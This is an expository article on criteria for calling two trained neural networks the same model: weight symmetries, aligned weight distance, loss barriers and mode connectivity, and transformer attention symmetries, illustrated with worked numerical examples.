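# Functional and weight-space criteria for when two trained neural networks count as the same model

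## Weights, activations and outputs: what is compared when two networks are called the same

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. Training runs the network on examples of a task, such as labelling photographs, and adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs are mostly right. Two networks of the same design, trained separately on the same data, usually score about equally well, but hardly any weight in one equals the corresponding weight in the other. Whether they count as the same model depends on whether one compares their weights, the intermediate numbers they compute (their activations), or their outputs. These comparisons often give different answers.

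A company that replaces a deployed classifier with a retrained one cares mainly whether users get the same answers, so it can compare outputs. A researcher who has worked out how one network does its task, and wants the explanation to hold for another network trained the same way, needs to compare their internals, because the two could reach the same answers through different computations.

### What a network consists of

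A network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, usually adds a constant called a bias, and applies a simple fixed function to the result. The number it passes on is its activation. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, how many units each has, and how they connect. Together, the architecture and the weights (including biases) determine the network's function, meaning the mapping from every possible input to an output.

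Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write a network as a chain of functions, f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽¹⁾, one per layer. For N inputs, the activations of a layer with D units form a matrix with N rows and D columns, which is the layer's representation of those inputs. The final layer gives an output matrix with one column per class, and the class with the highest score in each row is the prediction for that input. Output columns have a fixed meaning, so if column 3 stands for "cat" in one network, it does in the other too. But there is no reason to expect the third unit of a hidden layer to do the same job in both networks, and this causes much of the difficulty in comparing internals.

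### Why two runs of one recipe end apart

A training run starts from random initial weights and uses the training examples in random order, both fixed by a random seed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compared these two sources of randomness in language models with 300 million weights, training five models for each condition. The standard deviation of the final loss (the measure of error that training is designed to lower) was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Either source alone seems to produce nearly as much spread as both together, though five models per condition give only a rough estimate.

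In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks under identical conditions, including the order of the data, but altered as little as a single weight in one of the two. Even a change this small reliably led the networks to different solutions when it was made early in training, but not when it was made later.

Even with a fixed seed, retraining may not reproduce the same weights. *The FID Lottery* (2026) describes 24 retrainings of an image generator with the same initial weights, data order and training noise. Only the order in which several graphics processors added up rounded numbers could vary. The final weights still differed by about 5 to 6% of their overall length, and by 33% in one run. If two models must have identical weights to count as the same, then running one script twice with the same seed can produce different models.

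### A network small enough to check by hand

Even large differences in weights can be empty. Take a network with one input, two hidden units and one output:

f(x) = 1·relu(2x) + 3·relu(−x)

Here relu(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The input weights are (2, −1), the output weights are (1, 3), and there are no biases. The first unit is active only for positive x and the second only for negative x, so f(x) is 2x when x is positive and −3x when x is negative.

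Swapping the two units, each with its input and output weight, only changes the order of the two terms in the sum. If we instead multiply the first unit's input weight by 0.1 and its output weight by 10, its term becomes 10·relu(0.2x), which is still 2x for positive x and 0 otherwise.

| Network | Input weights | Output weights | Activations at x = 1 | Activations at x = −1 | Outputs at x = 1, x = −1 |
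|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, −1) | (1, 3) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 2, 3 |
| Swapped | (−1, 2) | (3, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | 2, 3 |
| Rescaled | (0.2, −1) | (10, 3) | (0.2, 0) | (0, 1) | 2, 3 |

The weights and activations differ, but the outputs agree at these two inputs and at every other. With the four weights treated as coordinates, the swapped copy is √26, or about 5.1, from f, and the rescaled copy is about 9.2 away. A network with all four weights at zero outputs 0 for every input, yet it is only about 3.9 from f, closer than either exact copy.

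Both changes are symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's function f unchanged. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) define a symmetry as a change g that satisfies f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for all weights θ and all inputs x.

Swapping units generalises to permutation symmetry, which Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) derive in *Git Re-Basin*. Let P be a matrix that reorders the units of a layer with weights W and biases b. The activation function treats each unit separately, so reordering before or after it gives the same result, and the next layer can undo the reordering. The replacements W → PW, b → Pb and W_next → W_next Pᵀ therefore leave the output unchanged. A layer of d units has d! orderings. Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent settings of the weights for a plain network with three hidden layers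 of 512 units, and 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a common image classifier. They say that only the random seed determines which of these a training run reaches.

Rescaling symmetry exists because relu(αz) = α·relu(z) for any positive α. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. Since α can be any positive number, each network has infinitely many rescaled copies, some of them arbitrarily far from the original in weight space. The available symmetries depend on the architecture. Zhao and colleagues note that a network built on tanh, an S-shaped activation function, instead allows the signs of a unit's input and output weights to be flipped, and that the attention layers of a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) allow a family of compensating matrix changes to two of their weight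 matrices.

Two networks can compute the same function without being related by symmetry. The networks relu(2x) + 0·relu(x) and relu(2x) + 0·relu(−x) compute the same function because the second unit's output is multiplied by zero, yet no reordering or positive rescaling turns one into the other. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) therefore treats equality of function and equality up to symmetry as two distinct relations on weights. Networks with different architectures can also compute the same function. For example, f equals relu(x) + relu(x) + 3·relu(−x), which has three hidden units. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that researchers look for this kind of equality when they prune or compress a network.

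### Exactly the same and nearly the same

Exact equality of function is an equivalence relation. Every network has the same function as itself; if A matches B, then B matches A; and if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. The last property, transitivity, matters most because it makes it possible to sort all networks into separate classes, so that "the same model" can mean "in the same class". Equality up to symmetry is also an equivalence relation, since any symmetry can be undone and applying two in a row gives another symmetry.

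Comparing outputs still requires choosing what counts as an output. A classifier whose scores are double another's picks the same label for every input but computes a different function. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) treat such a pair as equivalent in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, but someone who uses the scores to measure confidence would not.

Independently trained networks hardly ever pass an exact test. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers from different seeds to sort elliptic curves, objects from number theory, into two kinds. The average pair agreed on 99.2% of the test curves, but even the closest pair disagreed on about 0.5% of them, some 60 curves. In practice, people therefore call two networks the same when their similarity passes a chosen threshold.

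Sameness defined by a threshold on disagreement is not transitive. Suppose two classifiers count as the same if they disagree on at most 5% of inputs, and we compare them on 100 inputs. If A and B disagree only on inputs 1 to 4, and B and C only on inputs 5 to 8, each pair disagrees on 4% and counts as the same. But A and C disagree on all eight inputs, or 8%, so they do not count as the same. When B disagrees with each of them on 4% of inputs, 8% is the maximum disagreement between A and C, because wherever they differ, B must differ from at least one of them. If B instead differs from A and C on the same four inputs, A and C may agree completely.

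In mathematics, a tolerance is a relation that is reflexive and symmetric but need not be transitive. *Ordered Sets for Data Analysis* (2019) observes that similarity between objects is usually a tolerance and that its classes can overlap. A finding that two networks are "similar enough" therefore applies only to the pair that was compared. If a company retrains its classifier every month and each of ten successive updates disagrees with the previous version on 4% of inputs, every update passes the 5% rule, but the last version may differ from the first on as many as 40% of inputs.

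### Five criteria and what each one needs

Five tests are in common use.

- **Aligned weight distance:** one applies symmetries to one network to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's, and measures the distance that remains.
- **Straight low-loss path:** one moves in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and checks that the loss stays low on the way, with no "loss barrier" between the ends.
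- **Similar representations:** one gives both networks the same inputs and scores how alike a layer of each arranges them, often with CKA (centred kernel alignment), a score from 0 to 1.
- **Stitching:** one feeds the early layers of one network into the late layers of the other, usually through a small trained connecting layer, and sees whether the hybrid still works.
- **Output agreement:** one counts the share of inputs on which the two networks give the same answer.

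| Criterion | What it needs from each network | Same architecture? | Which inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned weight distance | All weights | Yes | None if one matches units by their weights; a sample if one matches them by activations |
| Straight low-loss path | All weights | Yes | Inputs with correct answers, to compute the loss along the line |
| Similar representations | Activations of a chosen layer | No; CKA also allows layers of different width | The same inputs for both; no correct answers needed |
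| Stitching | Layers one can run separately | No, if the connecting layer can convert between them | Inputs to train the connecting layer, and inputs with correct answers to score the hybrid |
| Output agreement | Outputs only | No, only the same set of possible answers | Held-out inputs (new ones from the training distribution), perturbed ones, or ones from another source; no correct answers needed |

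According to Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, a good measure should not depend on which inputs were sampled, should ignore symmetries, and should remain practical to compute for large networks. Raw weight comparison fails the second criterion, as the example network shows, and output comparison fails the first. Aligning the networks before comparing their weights addresses the symmetries, but Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best reordering is NP-hard beyond two layers, so in practice it has to be approximated. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues construct a measure that meets all three criteria, but only for networks built from polynomials. They write that ordinary networks do not appear to admit one. They have not proved this, but none of the five tests above is a counterexample.

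### Where the criteria part

The criteria differ on three questions, one of which is whether equal outputs imply equal internals. The copies of f have equal outputs and differ only mildly inside, since the same two units do the same two jobs in each. Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, describes a stronger case, in which two systems add numbers modulo p, as on a clock with p hours, and give identical answers with identical confidence. One stores a separate answer for every pair of numbers, and the other applies a single shared rule. Altering one stored answer need not affect any other, while altering the rule changes many at once. For p = 5, Lžičař counts 100 independent ways to change the lookup table's predictions and 4 to change the rule's. Because these systems were constructed rather than trained, they show that equal outputs can come from different internals, but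 not how often training produces such pairs. Konda's 50 transformers were trained, and on the straight line between the weights of two of them, accuracy fell to about 44% on average at its worst point. But Konda did not align the networks first, so symmetry alone might account for the drop. It is safer to infer different internals from different outputs. Klabunde and colleagues reason that if outputs differ, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference.

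It is also unclear whether networks joined by a low-loss path perform the same computation. Loss is an average over inputs, so networks along the path can all have low loss while making errors on different inputs or reaching correct answers by different means. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, adds that two networks in one connected low-loss region may still respond differently to disturbances in further training. Truong reasons from what the two comparisons measure and does not test paths experimentally.

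Two networks that agree on every tested input can still differ on untested ones. The network g(x) = relu(2x) agrees with f on every positive number, so a million positive test inputs would give 100% agreement, but at x = −1 f outputs 3 and g outputs 0. Something similar happens with trained networks. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that initial weights and data order made no difference to accuracy on inputs like the training data, but on inputs of a different kind accuracy often varied by 10% or more between seeds, and by over 90% in the extreme case. Two networks must disagree at least as often as their accuracies differ, so in that case they gave different answers to nearly all the unfamiliar inputs. A backdoor creates this kind of difference deliberately. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a digit classifier to output "9" whenever an image contained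 a small black diamond. Comparing outputs on clean images is likely to miss this change, however many images are tested.

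## The same weights after correcting for symmetry

If reordering and rescaling the units of one network turns its weights into those of another, the two must agree on every input, including untested ones. This is the best reason to judge sameness by weights, since the other four criteria all depend on a choice of inputs. Testing only positive numbers cannot distinguish f(x) = 1·relu(2x) + 3·relu(−x) from g(x) = relu(2x), but comparing their weights can, because g has no unit that responds to negative x. Comparing weights would also reveal a backdoor that only a small black diamond triggers.

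Weights that match after correcting for symmetry guarantee the same function, but networks with the same function need not have matching weights. Whether they do depends on the activation function, the layer widths and the particular weights.

### When a function determines its weights

For the example network f, the function determines the weights up to symmetry. To compute f, any two-unit network of this form without biases needs one unit for positive x and one for negative x. The slope on the positive side, 2, is the product of one unit's input and output weights, and the slope on the negative side, −3, is the product of the other's. The only remaining choices are how to split each product (rescaling) and which unit to list first (reordering). Mathematicians call weights identifiable when the function determines them up to such symmetries.

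The oldest results concern smooth, S-shaped activation functions. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, credit Sussmann (1992) with showing that weights can fail to be identifiable because the network is larger than necessary, and with giving conditions under which the smallest version is unique. For example, a·tanh(x) + b·tanh(x) is the same function for every a and b that add up to 3, but the single unit 3·tanh(x) computes it without that freedom. Fefferman (1994) obtained a stronger result for tanh networks with many layers, giving conditions under which the function determines the architecture as well as the weights, up to reordering units and flipping signs. According to *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023), sigmoid units allow a similar flip, but it leaves a constant that a bias must absorb.

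Theorems of this kind usually exclude only special coincidences among the weights. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) call such assumptions standard in this literature and say that their own fail only on a negligible set of weights. A tanh network trained from random initial weights probably meets these assumptions. Most image classifiers use ReLU, however, for which the theory is more complicated.

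A useful test case is a digit classifier with 784 pixel inputs, three hidden layers of 512 ReLU units and ten outputs. In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) studied architectures with a single output, at least two units in every hidden layer, and layers that never widen from input to output. For each such architecture, they constructed a network whose weights are shared, up to reordering and positive rescaling, by every "general" network of that architecture that computes the same function. The "general" class excludes degenerate cases and contains almost all networks.

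Phuong and Lampert's proof uses the folds in the network's function. A ReLU network's output is made of flat pieces, and each unit creates a fold where its weighted sum crosses zero. Folds from the first hidden layer are straight, while folds from later layers bend where they cross earlier ones, so the bends can show which layer a fold came from. The position of a first-layer fold then gives that unit's weights and bias up to scale. Once the first layer is recovered, one can remove it and recover the second layer in the same way. This fails when too few folds cross, because a fold from a later layer may then look just like one from the first. Phuong and Lampert chose their network so that enough folds cross.

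The digit classifier never widens before its output layer, but it has ten outputs instead of one. A larger gap is that the theorem guarantees only that each architecture has at least one suitable network. There is no particular reason to expect training to end at a network with such well-connected folds.

*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) covers the opposite case, in which no hidden layer is narrower than the input. The digit classifier doesn't meet this condition, since its hidden width of 512 is less than its input width of 784. The paper proves that, under this condition, weights with no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling fill a positive volume, so weights drawn at random have some chance of being among them. Weights with additional, "hidden" symmetries also fill a positive volume, for every ReLU architecture with a hidden layer.

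Hidden symmetries can arise easily. Suppose a second-layer unit computes relu(−h₁ − 2h₂ − 1), where h₁ and h₂ are activations of first-layer ReLU units. Neither activation is ever negative, so the unit always outputs 0, and small changes to its incoming weights don't affect the network's function. If two units in consecutive layers are never active on the same input, the weight between them can also change without affecting the function, because one of the two always outputs 0. A later layer can also map different activations from earlier layers to the same output, so the weights that produced those differences can change too.

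Grillo and Montúfar removed most of the restrictions on width. Every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has an open region of identifiable weights, so their result covers the digit classifier, which earlier results did not. In such a region, the number of independent ways to change the function equals the number of weights minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit can be rescaled without changing the function. For the digit classifier that is 932,362 − 1,536 = 930,826. For the function f it is 4 − 2 = 2, which matches its two slopes. The formula gives the maximum, and *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) shows that the actual number varies across weight space.

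Grillo and Montúfar also found open regions where removing any unit would change the function, but the weights can vary continuously in ways that reordering and rescaling do not explain. Trimming a ReLU network to its smallest size therefore does not ensure that its weights are unique.

None of these theorems shows that training ends in an identifiable region. The nearest evidence is an estimate by Grigsby and colleagues of how often randomly initialised networks have no hidden symmetries. This probability fell towards 0 as depth increased and rose towards 1 as width and input dimension increased together. Training could raise or lower it. Two deep ReLU networks therefore compute the same function if their weights match after correcting for symmetry, but they may also do so if the weights don't match.

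The identifiability theorems cover networks that compute exactly the same function, which independently trained networks hardly ever do. For those networks, the question that matters is whether nearly equal functions imply nearly equal weights. Phuong and Lampert distinguish this question, "inverse stability", from their own, and the theorems do not answer it. Answering it requires aligning real networks and measuring the distance between them.

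### Finding the best match

Write θ_A and θ_B for the lists of all weights in two networks of the same architecture, and π for a reordering of the hidden units in every layer. The aligned distance is

d(A, B) = min over π of ‖θ_A − π(θ_B)‖,

where the double bars denote ordinary straight-line distance. With input weights listed before output weights, f is (2, −1, 1, 3) and its swapped copy is (−1, 2, 3, 1), at a distance of √26, or about 5.1. Swapping the copy's units back reduces this to 0.

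Trying every reordering is out of the question for a large network, since ResNet50 has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ of them. The layers also interact: a new order for one layer changes which order suits the next. The joint problem is NP-hard, and Ainsworth and colleagues also proved that beyond two layers no polynomial-time approximation scheme can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best. Their method, weight matching, settles for improving one layer at a time:

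1. Start with every hidden layer of B in its original order.
2. Pick a hidden layer at random and hold the order of all the others fixed.
3. Score every pair made of one unit from A's layer and one from B's. The score multiplies corresponding incoming weights and adds up the products, then does the same for outgoing weights.
4. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, and reorder B's layer to match. This is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly and quickly.
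5. Move on to another hidden layer, and keep going through the layers until nothing changes.

For layer ℓ, the table of scores in step 3 is

W_ℓ^A P_(ℓ−1) (W_ℓ^B)ᵀ + (W_(ℓ+1)^A)ᵀ P_(ℓ+1) W_(ℓ+1)^B,

where the P matrices hold the current orders of the neighbouring layers. Maximising the total score is the same as minimising the distance, because reordering does not alter the length of θ_B.

For f and its swapped copy, the first unit of f scores 2·(−1) + 1·3 = 1 with the copy's first unit and 2·2 + 1·1 = 5 with its second. The second unit of f scores 10 and 1 with the same two units. The crosswise pairing is correct, and it has the higher total, 15 compared with 2 for pairing the units in order. A single assignment solves the problem because there is only one hidden layer. In deeper networks the procedure always stops, typically after seconds or a few minutes, but it may stop at an order that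 could be improved only by reordering several layers at once.

Searching over reorderings alone can also pair the wrong units. The rescaled copy of f has input weights (0.2, −1) and output weights (10, 3). Its units are already in the right order, at a distance of about 9.2 from f, but swapping them reduces the distance to about 8.0, so the search would prefer the wrong pairing. One way to fix this is to rescale both networks first, so that each unit's input and output weights are equally large. Both networks then have input weights (√2, −√3) and output weights (√2, √3), and the distance is 0. Ainsworth and colleagues mention rescaling and other symmetries but don't settle how much they matter. In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) note that continuous symmetries such as rescaling have been studied less than reordering, and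 derive cases in which the loss barrier between two minima has no upper limit.

Activation matching pairs units by what they do instead. One runs both networks on the same n inputs, so that each unit has a list of n activations, and chooses the reordering P of each layer that minimises

Σᵢ ‖z_i^A − P z_i^B‖²,

where z_i holds the layer's activations on input i. This is again a linear assignment problem, but now each layer has its own, independent of the rest, so an exact solution is easy to find. Weight matching needs no data at all and did about as well in Ainsworth and colleagues' experiments.

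Activation matching uses the sample of inputs only to choose the reordering. Any reordering leaves B's function unchanged, so if the distance between the weights after reordering were 0, the two networks would give the same output on every input, regardless of the sample.

### How far apart matched networks remain

In practice, the remaining distance is far from 0. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, 2024) measures the distance before and after matching between pairs of networks trained from different seeds. The networks were two image classifiers, VGG11 at four times its usual width and ResNet20 at sixteen times, and plain networks with three hidden layers of 512 units. The table gives averages over five trials.

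| Network | Data | Distance before | Distance after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 799.5 | 746.5 | 6.6% |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 7.0% |
| Plain network | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 121.9 | 100.0 | 17.9% |
| Plain network | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 81.2 | 64.8 | 20.3% |

Between 80% and 93% of the distance remained after matching. These figures are upper limits on the distance that symmetry cannot remove, because Ito and colleagues used an approximate search that may have missed better reorderings, and they did not correct for rescaling. Still, on this evidence, two ordinary training runs do not end at reordered copies of the same weights, even though matching made the loss barrier small or removed it.

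The explanation that Ito and colleagues offer rests on splitting each weight matrix into simple parts, known as its singular value decomposition:

W = Σᵢ sᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Each part measures how far the incoming activations point in the direction vᵢ, multiplies the result by a number sᵢ, and sends it out in the direction uᵢ. Parts with a large sᵢ can affect the output most. In the hidden layers of ten networks trained from different seeds, the values sᵢ were very similar, so the networks differed mostly in their directions. Reordering units can change these directions but not the values. Weight matching mainly aligns the directions with large sᵢ, and the activations entering a hidden layer also point mostly along those directions. The remaining directions can then account for most of the distance between two networks while contributing little to their usual outputs.

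They illustrate this with two 3×3 weight matrices (to two decimals):

| Matrix | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_a | (−0.40, 0.00, 0.21) | (1.06, 0.30, 0.52) | (0.61, −0.79, −0.24) |
| W_b | (−0.26, −0.32, −0.56) | (1.03, −0.16, 0.48) | (0.74, −0.11, −0.60) |

The distance between the two matrices is about 1.24, three quarters of the Frobenius norm of either one. Both have singular values of about 1.32, 0.96 and 0.28, and they share the input and output directions for the largest. For the input z = (0.974, −0.077, 0.213), which lies along the shared input direction, both matrices give about (−0.3, 1.1, 0.6), which relu turns into (0, 1.1, 0.6).

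W_a and W_b give different outputs on other inputs. For example, on (0.043, −0.859, −0.510), the second input direction of W_a, W_a gives about (0, 0, 0.8) after relu and W_b gives about (0.5, 0, 0.4). The distance between the weights therefore reflects a real difference in function, but that difference has no practical effect if activations in that direction never occur. Deciding whether a remaining distance matters thus requires choosing which inputs to consider, a choice that comparing weights was supposed to avoid.

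The account seems only partly sufficient for the larger networks. On a score where 1 means perfect alignment of directions, matched VGG11 and ResNet20 pairs reached about 0.2 at most. Ito and colleagues also searched directly for the reordering that gives the lowest loss at the average of the two networks' weights. This also produced small loss barriers, but it barely aligned the directions and left the VGG11 distance at 799.8. Aligned dominant directions can explain why weight matching works, but two networks can have a low barrier between them without that alignment.

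### The larger symmetries of attention

Transformers need a different correction, because their attention layers have far more symmetries than reordering allows. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers. An attention head scores how relevant each token is to each other one, then uses the scores to mix information from the tokens. With the tokens as the rows of a matrix x, one head computes

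softmax(x W_Q W_Kᵀ xᵀ) · x W_V W_Oᵀ,

where softmax turns each row of scores into proportions that add up to 1. The query and key matrices W_Q and W_K affect the result only through their product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix U, replacing W_Q with W_Q Uᵀ and W_K with W_K U⁻¹ leaves that product unchanged. The value and output matrices W_V and W_O have the same freedom, and since the layer adds up its heads, their order does not matter either.

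Tran and colleagues restate a 2025 theorem that these are the only symmetries of a standard attention layer if every matrix has full rank and no two heads have the same query-key product. Almost all weights meet both conditions, so trained attention layers should too. This result is stronger than those for deep ReLU networks, which guarantee only that some region of weights is identifiable. But it applies only to a single attention layer, not to a whole transformer.

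In an attention layer with 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, the compensating changes have 2·12·64² = 98,304 independent directions, compared with one for a ReLU unit. Two layers that compute the same function could therefore have query matrices that look unrelated.

The number of free directions depends on how the transformer encodes token positions. The older sinusoidal encoding adds a fixed pattern to the input and does not change the symmetries. Rotary encoding, now common in language models, inserts a rotation between W_Q and W_Kᵀ that depends on the distance between two tokens. A compensating matrix U must then commute with every such rotation, and Tran and colleagues prove that only matrices that rotate and scale fixed pairs of coordinates do. In the 12-head layer this reduces the number of free directions to 12·(64 + 64²) = 49,920, nearly all of them in the value and output matrices.

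Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, handle this freedom by comparing the products instead of the separate matrices. For each pair of heads, they add the squared distance between the query-key products to the squared distance between the value-output products. They then solve a linear assignment problem to pair the heads. For units in the ordinary layers between attention layers, they use weight matching much as before.

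The residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, has one more symmetry to correct. A common normalisation step, RMSNorm, divides this list by its size. Rotating the list does not change its size, so one can rotate the whole stream and adjust every layer's weights to compensate. Theus and colleagues show that models with the other common normalisation, LayerNorm, can be rewritten to have the same symmetry. They estimate a single best rotation for the whole network by applying an exact formula to the weights that read from and write to the stream. Using the wider set of symmetries, they found straight paths of low loss between independently trained GPT-2 language models, and between independently trained vision transformers.

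## A straight low-loss path between two networks

Most of the distance between two independently trained networks remains after their units are matched. The straight-path test checks whether that remaining distance affects performance on the task. If the loss stays low all along the straight line between them, every mixture of the two sets of weights, including their average, is a working network. Most settings of a network's weights give useless outputs, so the test is hard to pass.

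### The loss barrier

Let L(θ) be the loss of a network with weights θ. The point a fraction λ of the way from θ_A to θ_B is (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B, and the loss barrier is

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over λ from 0 to 1 of [L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − (1 − λ)L(θ_A) − λL(θ_B)].

The subtracted terms are what the loss would be at that point if it changed linearly from one network to the other. Two networks have linear mode connectivity (LMC) if their barrier is close to zero. A "mode" here is a low-loss solution that training reaches.

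The example network f has weights (2, −1, 1, 3), and its swapped copy has weights (−1, 2, 3, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5, 2, 2), which computes

2·relu(0.5x) + 2·relu(0.5x).

The averaged network correctly outputs 2 at x = 1, but at x = −1 it outputs 0 instead of 3. Both of its units respond only to positive x, so it computes g(x) = relu(2x). With squared error averaged over these two inputs, the loss is 0 at both ends of the line and 4.5 in the middle. The loss peaks at 4.56, one third and two thirds of the way along, so the barrier is 4.56 even though the two original networks compute the same function. Swapping the copy's units back gives the two networks the same weights and reduces the barrier to 0.

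Rescaling can cause the same problem. Halfway between f and its rescaled copy, the output at x = 1 is 1.1 × 5.5 = 6.05 instead of 2, even though the units are already in the right order. A barrier between unaligned networks is therefore no evidence that their functions differ.

Papers also differ in the baseline they subtract when measuring a barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues subtract the mean of the two end losses, while Theus and colleagues subtract a linear interpolation between them, as in the formula above. The two versions agree when the end losses are equal. If the losses are 0.2 and 0.4 and the loss rises evenly between them, the interpolated version gives a barrier of 0 and the mean version gives 0.1, because the worse end is 0.1 above the mean. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that their barrier can be positive even when some points on the line have a lower loss than either end.

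Some papers report the largest fall in accuracy instead of the largest rise in loss, and the two measures can lead to different conclusions. Ainsworth and colleagues aligned five digit classifiers and averaged their weights. Compared with the mean of the five, the averaged network had a higher training loss (0.014 versus 0.000) and a lower test loss (0.073 versus 0.129), but its test accuracy was slightly worse (98.3% versus 98.6%).

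### Straight and curved paths

Curved low-loss paths are much easier to find than straight ones. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov et al., 2018) and *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler et al., 2018) showed that a path of nearly constant loss can join separately trained networks. Both methods keep the two ends fixed and adjust the path between them until the loss is low all the way along. This works for nearly any pair of solutions, so it is of little use for deciding which pairs count as the same model.

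The example network shows why spare units make curved paths easy. With only two units, every path from f to its swapped copy, straight or curved, raises the loss. The first unit's input weight must go from 2 to −1, so it passes through 0. At that point only the other unit responds to the input, and one unit cannot fit both positive and negative inputs, so the loss is at least 2.

Now add a third unit with an output weight of 0, so that it has no effect. One can swap the first two units as follows:

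1. Set the spare unit's input weight to 2, then gradually shift the first unit's output weight to it.
2. The first unit is now idle, so set its input weight to −1, and gradually shift the second unit's output weight to it.
3. The second unit is now idle, so set its input weight to 2, and gradually shift the spare unit's output weight to it.

The function never changes along this route, yet the barrier on the direct line between the same two networks is still 4.56.

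Once two networks are aligned, the straight path between them is fixed. It also reveals more about the shape of the loss than a curved path does. A function is convex, or bowl-shaped, if it never rises above the straight line between any two points on its graph, so low barriers along the straight paths between many pairs of solutions suggest that the solutions lie in one basin. Ainsworth and colleagues considered only straight paths for this reason.

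### Shared checkpoints and the permutation conjecture

The test works best for networks that share early training. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Frankle and colleagues trained a network for a while, copied it, and continued training the two copies with different random data orders. Both copies inherit the same order of units, so they need no alignment. Copies of standard image classifiers that split after an early phase of training ended with almost no barrier between them, while copies that split at the very start often did not. This fits the finding of Kwok and colleagues that a tiny change to the weights leads training to a different solution only if it comes early. A shared start is not always enough, though. Juneja and colleagues (2022) found fine-tuned copies of one pretrained language model that were not connected.

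These results suggest a natural definition, in which two runs produce the same model if they settle into the same basin. But independently trained networks would almost never meet this definition, because their units come in different orders.

Entezari and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that the units of most networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, can be reordered so that no loss barrier remains on the straight path between any two of the networks. If this is right, most separate training runs reach the same basin, apart from the order of their units.

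Entezari and colleagues' evidence was indirect. They compared the barriers between independently trained networks with the barriers between randomly reordered copies of a single network, and could not tell the two apart statistically. Ainsworth and colleagues object that this would also happen if every pair of solutions had a barrier between them, whether or not they were reordered copies. Finding the reordering and showing that it removes the barrier is better evidence, but Entezari and colleagues managed this only for a network with one hidden layer, trained on handwritten digits.

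### Removing the barrier between image classifiers

In 2022, Ainsworth and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different initial weights and with different data orders, aligned each pair, and measured the loss along the straight line between them. To align the networks, they used weight matching, activation matching, and a slower search for the reordering of units that gives the lowest loss at the midpoint.

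On handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier between networks with three hidden layers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, weight matching did not remove the barrier between two VGG-16 or two ResNet20 image classifiers of the usual width. The barrier shrank as the networks became wider, and reached zero for ResNet20 only when the networks were many times wider than usual. This was the first zero barrier between independently trained ResNets. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the barrier between two ResNet50 networks of the usual width fell by 67% but did not disappear.

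They also report that their methods found no connection early in training and worked poorly on VGG networks trained on handwritten digits and on small networks trained at an unsuitable learning rate. They had trouble with ConvNeXt too, an image classifier whose design allows few reorderings that leave its function unchanged.

On CIFAR-10, only unusually wide networks gave the conjecture direct support, which is awkward because people use networks of ordinary width. Narrow networks still resemble each other in accuracy and in how their loss falls during training. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest that either their search misses the right reordering in narrow networks, or these networks are related in some other way.

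### Why averaging weakens the signal

Averaging two networks' weights can itself cause part of the loss barrier between them. *REPAIR* (Jordan et al., 2022) traces this part to reduced variance in the averaged network's activations.

Take a unit in the first hidden layer of one network and its matched partner in the other. Both receive the same input, so the weighted sum in the averaged network is exactly the average of their two weighted sums. If each sum has standard deviation σ across inputs and the two have correlation ρ, their average has standard deviation

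σ·√((1 + ρ)/2).

Averaging two perfectly matched units (ρ = 1) preserves their full standard deviation across images. With ρ = 0.5, the averaged unit keeps about 87% of it, and with ρ = 0, about 71%. The next layer receives this weaker signal and weakens it further. As a rough guide, ten layers that each keep 87% leave about 24%. The last layer then receives much the same activations for every image and can't distinguish them, even if every unit is matched correctly.

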